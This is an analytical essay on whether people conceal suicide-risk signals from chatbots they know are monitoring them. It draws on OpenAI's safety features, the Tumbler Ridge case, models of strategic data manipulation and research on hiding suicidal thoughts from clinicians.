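# Do People Hide Signs of Risk from AI Systems They Know Are Monitoring Them?

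## How do chatbots watch for risk, and what do users know about it?

Companies that run AI chatbots check conversations for signs that a user may be in danger, mainly of suicide or self-harm. In response, the chatbot may display a helpline number, or the company may alert a relative, close the account or, if the user seems about to attack other people, contact the police. These measures depend on what users choose to type, so they would be less effective if people who know about the checks withheld signs of risk.

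In the fall of 2024 Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, set up ChatGPT to act as a therapist called Harry. She was living with her parents and also seeing a human therapist. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, published in August 2026, draws on nearly 1,800 pages of her chats, in which she wrote that she was having suicidal thoughts and that they were getting in the way of her recovery. By her mother's account, she told nobody else how bad things had become, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. She died by suicide in early February 2025.

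ChatGPT's replies had urged Rottenberg to seek professional help and had given her the number for 988, the US suicide and crisis line. At the time, it could not alert a friend or relative. Her mother, Laura Reiley, learned of the chats only months later, and believes that without the chatbot, the people around her daughter would have seen more of her distress. She may be right, but one case isn't enough to establish that. Rottenberg may also have written so freely because nothing she wrote would leave the chat. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, saw shame in it and noted that ChatGPT never explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. It is unclear whether Rottenberg would still have written what she did if she had known that ChatGPT could alert her parents.

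Suicidal ideation means thinking about killing oneself (active ideation) or wishing to be dead (passive ideation). A risk signal is anything a person says or does that a system or a human uses to judge that the person may be in danger.

### From a message to an alert

ChatGPT is the world's most popular chatbot, with more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. OpenAI has described ChatGPT's safeguards in some detail, but the same details may not apply to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or Character.AI, which follow their own companies' rules.

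The first check happens inside the model that writes the replies. OpenAI trains it to respond to a statement of suicidal intent with supportive language, withhold instructions for self-harm and point the person to a crisis line. Nobody outside the chat learns of the statement at this stage. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that this training could become less reliable in very long conversations, so a model that gave the right answer early on might give a bad one much later. Two months later, it estimated that its newest models were more than 95% reliable on a set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty.

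OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training meant to help the model catch risk that builds up gradually, as well as risk that users state explicitly. For example, a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, to carry that context from one chat to another. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations.

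Those gains are relevant to hiding because a person who avoids stating their risk directly may still give indirect signals. But OpenAI published the percentages without the starting rates. The tests also measured replies to conversations that its staff had designed to resemble high-risk situations, and did not measure whether the model could detect a real person who was trying not to be noticed.

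A second layer of monitoring runs alongside the model. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match known files. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, usually by scoring it and comparing the score with a cut-off. The intervention threshold is the level of reported or detected risk at which a system or a person takes action. A lower threshold identifies more people in danger but also flags more people who are not.

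The trade-off between missed cases and false alarms is worse when the risk is rare. A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the test is right 99% of the time, screening 10,000 people will probably find the one who is sick, but it will also flag about 100 who are healthy. OpenAI accepts some false alarms for this reason, and it has also acknowledged cases where a classifier underrated the severity of what someone had written.

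People become involved at the third stage, escalation, when a case passes from the chatbot to a human reviewer, a relative, a crisis service or the police. At OpenAI, the case goes to a human reviewer before any of the others. Trained staff read the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, because an automated flag may miss intent or nuance. They can dismiss the case or take it further. Even specialists sometimes disagree about such material. When OpenAI had clinicians grade the model's replies to sensitive conversations, they agreed with each other between 71% and 77% of the time.

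### Danger to oneself and danger to others

What the reviewers can do depends on who is at risk. For an adult who may be suicidal, the furthest step OpenAI describes is a message to someone the user has chosen. The company launched this feature, Trusted Contact, on May 7, 2026. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user names one adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If the automated systems later detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may contact this person and suggests ways to start the conversation first. A small team then reviews the case, and OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short email, text or app notification with the general reason and a link to advice, but no transcript.

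The user sees the warning before any human has judged the case, so some people will learn that the system flagged their words even though reviewers later decide that no message is necessary.

OpenAI can alert a teenager's parent even if the teenager has not chosen an emergency contact. Once the parent and teenager have linked their accounts, reviewers who see signs of acute distress notify the parent by email, text and phone alert unless the parent has opted out, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Parents cannot read the chats. OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of teen settings, in August 2026.

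How often these alerts arrive is disputed. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen parent-linked accounts without triggering an alert. The institute is part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media and takes funding from AI companies and philanthropies. Across all the tests, 450 prompts triggered two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. Based on the alerts they received, the testers thought the system responds more to a pattern built up over time than to the severity of what a teenager says. If so, it might treat real teenagers differently from scripted accounts. Still, the testers also found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals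 they considered warranted, and these referrals don't require a reviewer or a parent.

In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy, but that it might refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Its posts of April and May 2026 make the same distinction, reserving police for danger to other people and using helplines, relatives or chosen contacts when users are a danger to themselves. Teenagers may be an exception, because when OpenAI introduced parental controls, it said it was still working out when to contact police or other emergency services, for example if a teenager's life were in imminent danger and no parent answered.

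The rules on violence changed, largely because of a mass shooting. Police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's systems had flagged her account in June 2025, and staff had reviewed and banned it without telling the police. About a dozen employees had looked at the account, and some recommended reporting it to the police, but leadership overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April.

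About two weeks after the attack, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that reviewers had not seen the credible and imminent planning that the threshold then required. She wrote that the company had since loosened its criteria because a user may pose an imminent risk without ever mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the newer rules, OpenAI would have referred the account. Her letter also disclosed that the attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after police released the attacker's name, so the ban had not ended her use of the product.

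Since July 2026, OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it shuts a teenager's account over violence, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, the company announced on October 30 that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI gave no baseline, so nobody outside the company can tell whether referrals have risen, or by how much.

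OpenAI decides whether to make these referrals. According to the legal analysis *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), US and Canadian law allow a company to disclose personal information to the authorities in an emergency but do not require it to. OpenAI counts government requests for user data separately. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

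### What the 0.15% counts

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. NPR applied that rate to 900 million users and got more than 1.35 million people a week. In the same analysis, OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent, including ideation without a plan.

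The 0.15% is the share of ChatGPT users who wrote something explicit about suicidal planning or intent that OpenAI's tools recognized, not the share who are suicidal. It leaves out someone who had a plan but spent the week asking only about recipes. It also leaves out someone who wrote only that they were tired of everything, because that is not an explicit indicator of planning or intent. False alarms, on the other hand, raise the figure. OpenAI warned that with events this rare, a small change in the measuring method can change the result considerably, and it called the estimate an initial one that might change materially.

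So the figure is only a rough measure of disclosure. It is large enough to show that a great many people tell chatbots such things, but a count of conversations cannot show how many others were in the same state that week and did not say so.

### What users know

People can learn from a notice, a published rule, an on-screen message or experience that a system is checking their messages. Monitoring is visible if a person knows about it in any of these ways. Discreet monitoring is not shown at the moment of use. A company may still disclose it in published rules, but if the company discloses it nowhere, it is covert.

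Some of ChatGPT's monitoring is visible to users, and some is disclosed but easy to miss. The Trusted Contact warning appears on screen during the conversation that triggered it, and a ban is visible after the fact. OpenAI's website describes the classifiers and the staff who read flagged chats, but a user who never reads company blog posts could go years without hearing of them. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's transcription, one of the five welcome screens in ChatGPT for Teens includes a promise of extra care with sensitive topics and perhaps a reminder to take a break, but no mention of reviewers or alerts to parents.

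Even Trusted Contact, a ChatGPT feature designed to be seen, can be hard to find. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee, who used ChatGPT, had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had her editor or several other users she asked. A colleague who had never used the chatbot then opened an account, and nothing in the setup mentioned it. When asked directly, ChatGPT first suggested a mix-up with another app, and confirmed that the feature existed only after Chatterjee insisted. This was partly because Trusted Contact did not yet cover the version they were using. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when a typed conversation shows suicidal thoughts and serious distress, which would mean that some people first hear of the feature during a crisis. The company reported good adoption but gave no numbers.

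Chatterjee's piece shows how easy the feature is to miss, but she spoke to only a handful of people, so it can't show what a billion users believe about who reads their chats. Those beliefs affect whether people hide signs of risk, and they can be wrong in either direction. An adult may assume that no human sees a conversation, though staff read the flagged ones. A teenager may assume that one mention of self-harm will reach a parent within minutes, though the Institute's testers could hardly trigger an alert. Someone who has followed the news since Tumbler Ridge knows that OpenAI reports users to the police, but probably doesn't know that the company treats threats against others differently from suicidal thoughts. That person may hide suicidal thoughts for fear of being reported, though OpenAI would not report them to the police if it follows its stated policy.

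### Three ways of hiding

Concealment means denying or not mentioning suicidal thoughts or other signs of risk. For example, someone who is having suicidal thoughts might answer "no" when asked about suicide, or never raise it. Underreporting means admitting a risk but describing it as milder than it is, as when a person with a suicide plan mentions only feeling low now and then. Displacement means disclosing the risk instead to another person, service or system that they believe isn't monitoring them.

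One person can show concealment, underreporting and displacement in the same week, with different listeners. Rottenberg concealed her suicidal thoughts from her therapist. She seems to have underreported to her parents, since by Thanksgiving she had used the word "depression" with them but gone no further. It is less clear whether her turn to ChatGPT was displacement. It was if she chose the chatbot because she thought no one was watching there, but not if she chose it because it was free, available at four in the morning and would not react with shock. Her family knew just as little in either case.

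Her case also shows why monitoring should be considered separately from its consequences. A person can know that a system reads their messages and not mind. Earlier in 2026, Whiteside and her colleagues ran focus groups with people from their peer support groups who had lived through suicidal thoughts or attempts, and asked how chatbots could serve them better. The participants knew that a system would be monitoring them and wanted it to act. They asked to be able to name a trusted contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

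They had also already told other people about their suicidal thoughts, which makes them unusual. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never opened up to anyone may be more reluctant to sign up, and that people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others. Someone who feels that way may be trying to prevent the same kind of text message to their mother that other users want the system to send.

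If researchers tell one group that a computer will scan their answers, but nothing further happens to anyone, they learn how people respond to being watched, but not how the same people would answer if a high score led to a call to a parent or a visit from the police.

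## How would hiding weaken the signal?

Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT things that she kept from her therapist. One way to explain such behavior is to treat disclosure as a choice, in which a person speaks if they expect the help to outweigh the cost. The help might be treatment, or just the relief of telling someone. The costs might include other people's judgment, the feeling of burdening them, losing control over what happens next, a visit from the police or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. In symbols, the person speaks if

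p × H > (q₁ × C₁) + (q₂ × C₂) + …

where p is the chance of getting help, H is how much that help would be worth, and each q is the chance of a particular cost C.

These chances are the person's own guesses, and they may be far off. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, Blanchard and Farber (2018) studied 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. They concluded that clients weigh the risks and benefits of speaking but may exaggerate the consequences. Clients mainly feared involuntary hospitalization, which they thought could follow from admitting even mild suicidal thoughts.

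A notice that a chatbot checks for suicide risk could therefore make people either less or more open about suicidal thoughts. Someone who assumed that nobody would read the chat now has a new reason to hold back, while someone who expected the company to call the police may be relieved to learn that it would only message a friend.

Some evidence suggests that people do weigh things up like this. In *The decision-making process for disclosing suicidal ideation and behavior*, most of the 40 suicide attempt survivors interviewed described informally weighing the pros and cons before telling family or friends. But they may have remembered the decision as more orderly than it was. In *The drive to disclose*, Carbone and Loewenstein argue that most models make disclosure look too calculated, when much of it is impulsive and more like hunger. Of 195 people in their survey who had confessed something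 anonymously online, 87% did so at least partly to vent. Someone venting to a chatbot may not think about who is reading, in which case a monitoring notice would change little.

People also choose how much to say. In one model that Carbone and Loewenstein review, people decide to disclose because of what they hope to gain, and consider the risks only when they later decide how much to reveal. If that is right, a notice might lead more people to understate their risk than to hide it entirely. Partial disclosure is already common. Kobrinsky and Ammerman (2026), in *Initial Suicide‐Related Disclosure Characteristics, Motivations, and Outcomes Based on Sexual Orientation*, surveyed 259 US adults who had told someone about suicidal thoughts or behavior. The first time they did so, about a quarter held back something more serious, such as a plan or an attempt.

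### When an answer has consequences

Suppose a company builds its detector from conversations people wrote when they didn't expect their words to trigger anything. It then announces that some statements will lead to a message to a relative. That changes the consequences of speaking, so people may write differently, but the detector will still rely on patterns from the old conversations.

Economists have two names for this kind of problem. Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The Lucas critique, named after Robert Lucas, holds that data from an old policy can't safely predict the effects of a new one, because people change their decisions when the policy changes. Lucas's best-known example was the link between high inflation and low unemployment. Governments could not simply raise inflation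 to reduce unemployment, because workers and firms would come to expect the inflation. Similarly, if people hide signs of risk from a chatbot, a phrase that used to signal danger might disappear from dangerous conversations and remain mainly in jokes and song lyrics.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call a measure's breakdown "adversarial" when the person causing it has different goals from whoever uses the measure. That is a harsh word for a frightened person who may want help as much as the company wants to provide it, and may only want to avoid the hospital.

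The strength of the response matters too. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model a decision-maker who sees only what people choose to show, which they write as

x = η + mβγ

Here η is what a person would show if nothing depended on it, β is how strongly the decision-maker responds to x, m is how easily anyone can distort the data, and γ is how much this particular person does so. Frankel and Kartik were thinking of borrowers and websites that push x up to gain something. Someone who wants to avoid an intervention would push x down, so the sign is reversed, but the same reasoning applies.

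Hiding makes the signal less informative because γ varies from person to person. A mild statement could come from someone at low risk or from someone at high risk who hides a lot, and the decision-maker can't tell which. A larger β makes this worse. If γ were the same for everyone, the decision-maker could correct for the distortion.

Frankel and Kartik prove that the decision-maker does best by committing to respond less strongly than the data seem to justify. In their illustration, a decision-maker who ignores distortion sets β, the strength of the response, at 1, and one who keeps adjusting to people's reactions settles at 0.7. The most accurate choice might be 0.6, because people then distort less. This suggests that people would be more honest with a chatbot that responded more gently to a given statement. But the decision-maker in the model cares only about accuracy, and a response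 mild enough to keep everyone talking may be too mild for someone who has a plan.

Another option is to retrain the detector on conversations written after the announcement. According to *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026), Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which repeated retraining can overcome this kind of feedback. However, retraining requires knowing which users were really at risk, and anyone who hid successfully would be labeled safe in the new data.

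In at least one case, an announced consequence seems to have led to more deaths. In the United States, the *Tarasoff* ruling required therapists to warn potential victims when a patient made a real threat to someone's life. States adopted such rules at different times and in different forms. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, used those differences to estimate the rules' effect and found that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides. One explanation is that patients avoided treatment that would have prevented violence, though a homicide count can't show what patients held back or why. The finding also concerns violence to others, and people may respond differently to a rule about suicide.

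### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot has 100,000 users, and 200 of them are at risk. Its detector flags 80% of the at-risk users who speak openly, 10% of those who conceal or underreport their risk, and 0.1% of everyone else.

If nobody masks, the detector finds 160 of the 200. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,800 users, or about 100 people. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 62%.

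Now the company posts a notice, and 40% of the at-risk users start to mask. The detector finds 96 of the 120 who still speak openly and 8 of the 80 who mask, or 104 in all. False alarms stay at about 100, so precision falls to 51%. Reviewers now read almost one false alarm for every at-risk user they find, up from about 0.6. That matters if reviewers are scarce. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up.

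The lack of a flag also becomes less reassuring. Masking raises the number of at-risk users among the unflagged from 40 (about 0.04%) to 96 (about 0.10%). Nobody looking at a typical unflagged account would notice the difference, because the rate is still only about one in a thousand.

So far, everyone at risk has been equally likely to mask. Suppose instead that 40 of the 200 are at the highest risk and that 80% of them mask, compared with 30% of the other 160. The number of people masking is still 80 and the detector still finds 104 people, but it finds only about 10 of the 40 at highest risk. Masking has cut the detection rate in this group from 80% to about 25%, which can't be seen from the total.

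Surveys give some reason to doubt that people at the highest risk hide the most, even though they might have the most to hide, since a person with a plan is the most likely to face the police or a hospital. Mérelle, Foppen and colleagues (2018), in *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, analyzed a Dutch health survey in which 719 adults reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. Those with frequent thoughts or severe distress were less likely to have kept their thoughts to themselves. *Non-disclosing youth*, an Australian survey, found a similar but weak link between more severe thoughts and telling a mental health professional.

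Neither survey tested what happens when people know that a severe answer will trigger a response, and both missed anyone who hid their thoughts from the survey. If the pattern were reversed, with only 20% of the highest-risk group masking and 45% of the others, the detector would again find 104 people in all, but they would include about 26 of the 40 at highest risk. The total therefore doesn't show whether the detector found a quarter of the highest-risk group or two-thirds of it.

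### How much more good must a visible safeguard do?

In the example, a safeguard that nobody notices finds 160 people and a visible one finds 104. To do as much good overall, the visible safeguard must do about 1.5 times as much good for each person it finds (160/104). This could happen if people accept help more readily from a contact they chose themselves than from one they didn't expect.

The break-even figure depends heavily on how many people mask. If m is the share of at-risk users who do so, it is

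0.8 / (0.8 − 0.7m)

This gives about 1.1 when 10% mask and 1.2 when 20% do. If everyone masks, it rises to 8.

The break-even figure also depends on two other assumptions. Some people would hide their thoughts from a chatbot out of shame or habit, even if they had never heard of monitoring. If 20% already masked before the notice, the unnoticed safeguard would find 132 people instead of 160, and the break-even figure would drop to about 1.3. It would also drop to about 1.3 if a better detector caught 40%, rather than 10%, of those who mask. OpenAI's training on indirect and gradual signs of risk could raise that share.

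The figure can be higher if people in the highest-risk group mask more often than others. If 80% of that group mask, and finding one of them does five times as much good as finding anyone else, a visible safeguard must do about twice as much good per person found.

The ratio also leaves out effects on two groups. People who fall silent lose their chance of detection, and the chatbot also can't respond to what they would have said, even with a helpline number. Other people may speak more freely, or feel safer, because they know that someone would act. These might include the people in Ursula Whiteside's focus groups, who wanted chatbots to act. A full comparison would subtract the harm to the first group and add the benefit to the second, but nobody has measured either for a chatbot.

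Keeping a safeguard unnoticed may also be hard. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, warn that secrecy is not a robust defense against people who adapt to a classifier, because details leak and outsiders can often learn about the classifier from its decisions. A teenager whose parent receives an alert learns something about the detector, and so do any friends the teenager tells. The 160 is therefore better understood as the number a discreet safeguard might find at first.

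### Why a fall in flags proves little

In the example, the notice cuts the number of flags from about 260 to 204. A company that saw this might conclude that its users were hiding, or it might announce that they were doing better. The count alone supports neither conclusion, because very different events would produce it:

| What happened | Flags | At-risk users found | At-risk users missed |
|---|---|---|---|
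| No change | 260 | 160 | 40 |
| 80 at-risk users masked their risk | 204 | 104 | 96 |
| 70 at-risk users left for another service | 204 | 104 | 26, plus the 70 who left |
| 70 at-risk users recovered | 204 | 104 | 26 |
| The detector got worse and caught 52% of at-risk users | 204 | 104 | 96 |
| The detector got better and raised 44 false alarms instead of 100 | 204 | 160 | 40 |

Displacement is especially easy to mistake for success. If 70 at-risk users leave, the risk among the remaining unflagged users falls from about 0.04% to 0.03%, just as it would if those 70 had recovered. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) studies a formal version of this problem, in which people decide whether to take part based on the classifier that will screen them. Its examples include hiring and school admissions, where the people who stay away never appear in the data.

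Regression to the mean can also make flags fall. Extreme measurements tend to be partly luck, so the next measurement is usually less extreme. Suppose the company checks the same 260 flagged users a month later, and the detector's errors are independent from month to month. The detector would flag about 128 of the 160 who are really at risk and almost none of the 100 false alarms. Flags would fall by about half even though nobody had hidden anything or recovered. Flags can also fall for this reason if a company introduces a notice right after an unusually bad month.

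Detectors also change often. In August 2026 the research group Transluce published tests of 77 variants of AI systems released between May 2024 and July 2026, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Transluce tested the replies, not the classifiers that flag accounts, but a company that compares flags from before and after a notice may also be comparing two different versions of its detector. Running both versions on the same stored conversations would show how much of a fall in flags came from the update.

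The company could address several of these problems by showing the notice to a random half of users and comparing the two halves over the same weeks, with the same detector. A bad month or a software update would then affect both groups equally. But the test would have to be large. With 50,000 users in each half, the rates in the example would produce about 130 flags without the notice and 102 with it. Chance alone would produce a gap of 15 or more about a third of the time, so a gap of 28 would be suggestive at best. With 500,000 users in each half, the expected gap would be 280, and chance would rarely produce one above 100. Users who weren't shown the notice might still read about it in the news, which would shrink the difference.

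Randomization would show that the notice had reduced flags, but not whether people were hiding signs of risk, leaving or feeling better. Telling these apart requires a measure of risk that doesn't depend on the detector, such as a confidential survey of both groups, including people who have stopped using the chatbot. If both groups report equal risk but the notice group has fewer flags, people in that group are probably hiding signs of risk or using other services instead. Asking which services they use could help distinguish the two. If the notice group has fewer flags and also reports less risk, the notice may have helped.

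People may also hide signs of risk in the survey, especially if they think someone will act on their answers. Comparing two measures can still reveal hiding, however. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a phone interview less than 24 hours later. Some of those thoughts may have passed by then, but the gap would be hard to see with either measure alone.

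When people know what score triggers an intervention, the pattern of scores can also reveal underreporting. Suppose a questionnaire leads to a phone call at a score of 10. If people lower their answers to avoid the call, there should be more scores just under 10, and fewer at or just above it, than among people who took the same questionnaire without the rule. This check won't catch people who deny everything, since their scores fall far below 10. It is also less useful for chatbots, whose users don't see a score or know the cut-off.

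Later outcomes, such as suicide attempts and deaths, are harder to hide, but they are rare. If one in 20 of the at-risk users attempted suicide over the next year, the unflagged group would include about two attempts without masking and five with it. To measure that difference reliably, a company would need data on millions of users, along with health records it doesn't normally have.

Even if the detector misses someone who later attempts suicide, that person may not have hidden anything. Richards and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, interviewed 26 patients who had reported no thoughts of self-harm on a health questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. Some had hidden their thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or a loss of autonomy. But many said they had not been suicidal when they answered, and several described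 unplanned attempts after heavy drinking.

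## Do people hide suicidal thoughts from professionals, and does more privacy help?

Most researchers on concealment ask people whether they ever hid suicidal thoughts from a professional, and why. Others run experiments that vary how private people's answers are, to see whether people admit to more when they have more privacy. The reasons people give suggest that they hide these thoughts mainly because they fear the consequences. The experiments suggest that this fear matters, but also that many people hide suicidal thoughts even when their answers are private.

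### How often people hide suicidal thoughts

*Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians* (Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had thought about suicide at some time in their lives. It asked whether they had ever denied or concealed suicidal thoughts from a doctor or clinician. The share who said yes ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States.

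Such a wide range is hard to interpret. Someone who has never discussed their mental health with a clinician may have had no reason to hide anything, and will probably answer no. A low figure could therefore mean that people are open with their doctors, or that few of them see a doctor about their mental health. Because the question uses the word "ever", a single denial twenty years ago also counts the same as one last week.

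American surveys tend to find high rates of nondisclosure. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) reports two online surveys from 2015, one of 2,011 adults of all ages and one of 2,499 adults aged 50 and over. Among those who had experienced suicidal thoughts, 37.8% of the first sample and 37.0% of the second had at some point avoided telling a clinician. Neither sample represents the whole country, though the similar results from two such different groups are reassuring. The surveys could not separate concealment from underreporting, because a patient who was planning suicide but admitted only to mild thoughts might have answered yes or no.

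The Australian survey *Non-disclosing youth* covered 513 people aged 16 to 25 who, within the past year, had both had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional. Of these, 39% said they had not told that professional about the thoughts, and eighty had never told anyone.

The 39% includes both people who lied and people whose professional never asked. Of the 191 who had not told their professional, 61 said one reason was that the professional had never raised the subject. Some may have had the thoughts before treatment began or after it ended. The researchers recruited through Facebook advertisements aimed partly at people interested in suicide prevention, and 84% of respondents were female, so the 39% may not hold for young Australians in general.

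Respondents who had attempted suicide were more likely to have told their professional than those who had not attempted it (77% vs. 47%). This fits the other surveys in which people at higher risk hid less, but a clinician can also learn of an attempt without the patient choosing to speak.

A study of therapy patients found a similar rate of hiding. *Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent?*, by Bloch-Elkouby, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues, cites Blanchard and Farber's finding that 31% of 547 patients reported having been dishonest about suicidal thoughts. Some of the 547 had presumably never had such thoughts, so the rate among those who had would be higher.

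All these figures miss people who also hid their suicidal thoughts from the researchers. Records of people who later died by suicide avoid that problem. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* (Roske, Ragnini and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which two-thirds of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts when a clinician last asked. Some of those denials may have been true, though. In *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, many patients said their own denials had been true.

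### The reasons people give

Fear of what a clinician might do comes up most often when researchers let people explain in their own words. Of the 66 therapy clients in Blanchard and Farber's *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, 70% said they had hidden their thoughts for fear of practical consequences outside therapy, mainly involuntary hospitalization. Shame and embarrassment were significant but secondary reasons. When the clients wrote about what their therapist could do to help them be more honest, nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled.

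Blanchard had earlier reported on 107 such clients in his doctoral dissertation, *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*. The results were much the same, but the samples may well overlap, so the dissertation adds detail more than independent support. The clients most commonly felt conflicted about hiding their suicidal thoughts. Many felt frustrated or guilty, and many felt safe or in control. Only a quarter thought hiding had hurt their progress in therapy, and most thought it had made no difference. If hiding seems harmless, even a modest fear of being hospitalized could be enough to stop someone from disclosing suicidal thoughts.

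Everyone in both samples had hidden suicidal thoughts, so neither study can show how common hiding is. The studies also can't show that fear of hospitalization caused the hiding, because they didn't include clients who told their therapists, and those clients may have been just as afraid. Blanchard notes that an unknown share of the clients were at only mild risk, and that the sample included few men or minority clients.

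Roske and colleagues looked for explanations that people had volunteered without a researcher present. In January 2025 they downloaded 98 of the most-viewed English-language TikTok videos about lying to a therapist or doctor about mental health. Of the 90 that gave a reason, 34% presented honesty as punished, most often with hospitalization. Another 31% were about managing other people's feelings and impressions, for example by keeping symptoms from parents or trying not to upset the therapist. Popular videos are not a fair sample of patients, and these covered psychiatric symptoms in general rather than suicidal thoughts specifically. Still, people evidently mention fear of punishment even when no researcher has asked about it.

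In their survey, Levy and colleagues asked respondents to choose from a list of reasons for withholding information. Embarrassment was the most common reason. Respondents selected it for 73% of the things they had withheld in the first sample and 71% in the second. They also selected not wanting to be judged or lectured (66% and 53%), not wanting to face a difficult next step such as medication or therapy (62% and 51%), and not wanting the information in their medical record (57% and 53%). These percentages combine suicidal thoughts with depression, abuse and sexual assault, so the ranking could be different for suicidal thoughts alone.

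In the 12-country survey, the most common reason was what Peterkin and colleagues call "negative internal experiences" (35.6%). That category could include both shame and fear, so the figure doesn't show which matters more.

The Australian survey shows how much the reasons people report depend on the list they are given. The most common reason for not telling a professional was concern that the professional would not keep the information confidential. Of the 191 people who had not told their professional, 133 (about 70%) chose this reason. The published figure is 25.9% because it is a share of all 513 respondents, though only those 191 could give a reason. The list didn't mention hospitals, but 18 people wrote in their own reason, and 11 of them described a fear of the consequences, such as hospitalization.

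*Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (Fox, Bettis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had been in mental health treatment and had a history of self-injury or suicidal thoughts. The barrier to disclosure they named most often was fear that the provider would tell a parent. They were more likely to tell friends than anyone else, and most likely to tell a health care provider if the provider asked directly. The researchers recruited through Instagram, and 95% of participants who gave their sex at birth were female, so the survey provides little evidence about boys.

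Shame and fear of consequences are hard to separate in practice. One patient interviewed for *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* called his or her thoughts "really embarrassing" and immediately complained about having them on record. Another worried that the therapist would call his wife. Survey researchers might classify the first patient's answer as embarrassment and the second's as a concern about confidentiality, though both patients dreaded other people finding out.

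A few of those patients had stayed quiet to spare others worry or stress. One wanted her providers to feel that they were helping, even when they weren't. Confidentiality would not remove her reason for staying quiet, because she was protecting the providers who were asking.

### When an answer can lead to a referral

If people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear the consequences, they should disclose more when they have less to fear. Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues compared what 780 psychiatric outpatients in New York told their clinicians with what they told research assistants, who were mostly psychology students in their early twenties. Patients disclosed suicidal intent to the research assistants in 10.4% of cases and to the clinicians in 5.6%.

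The difference may not come entirely from who was asking, because the questions and timing also differed. The research assistants asked whether patients had had suicidal thoughts with some intention of acting on them. The clinicians filled in a form afterwards, recording whether the patient had indicated an intent to die "at some point". A clinician might have heard the same words as the research assistant and decided that they didn't indicate an intent to die. The two meetings could also be up to two weeks apart, and intent can change in that time. The study's percentages can't be compared with the survey rates, because it measured intent, which is rarer than suicidal ideation.

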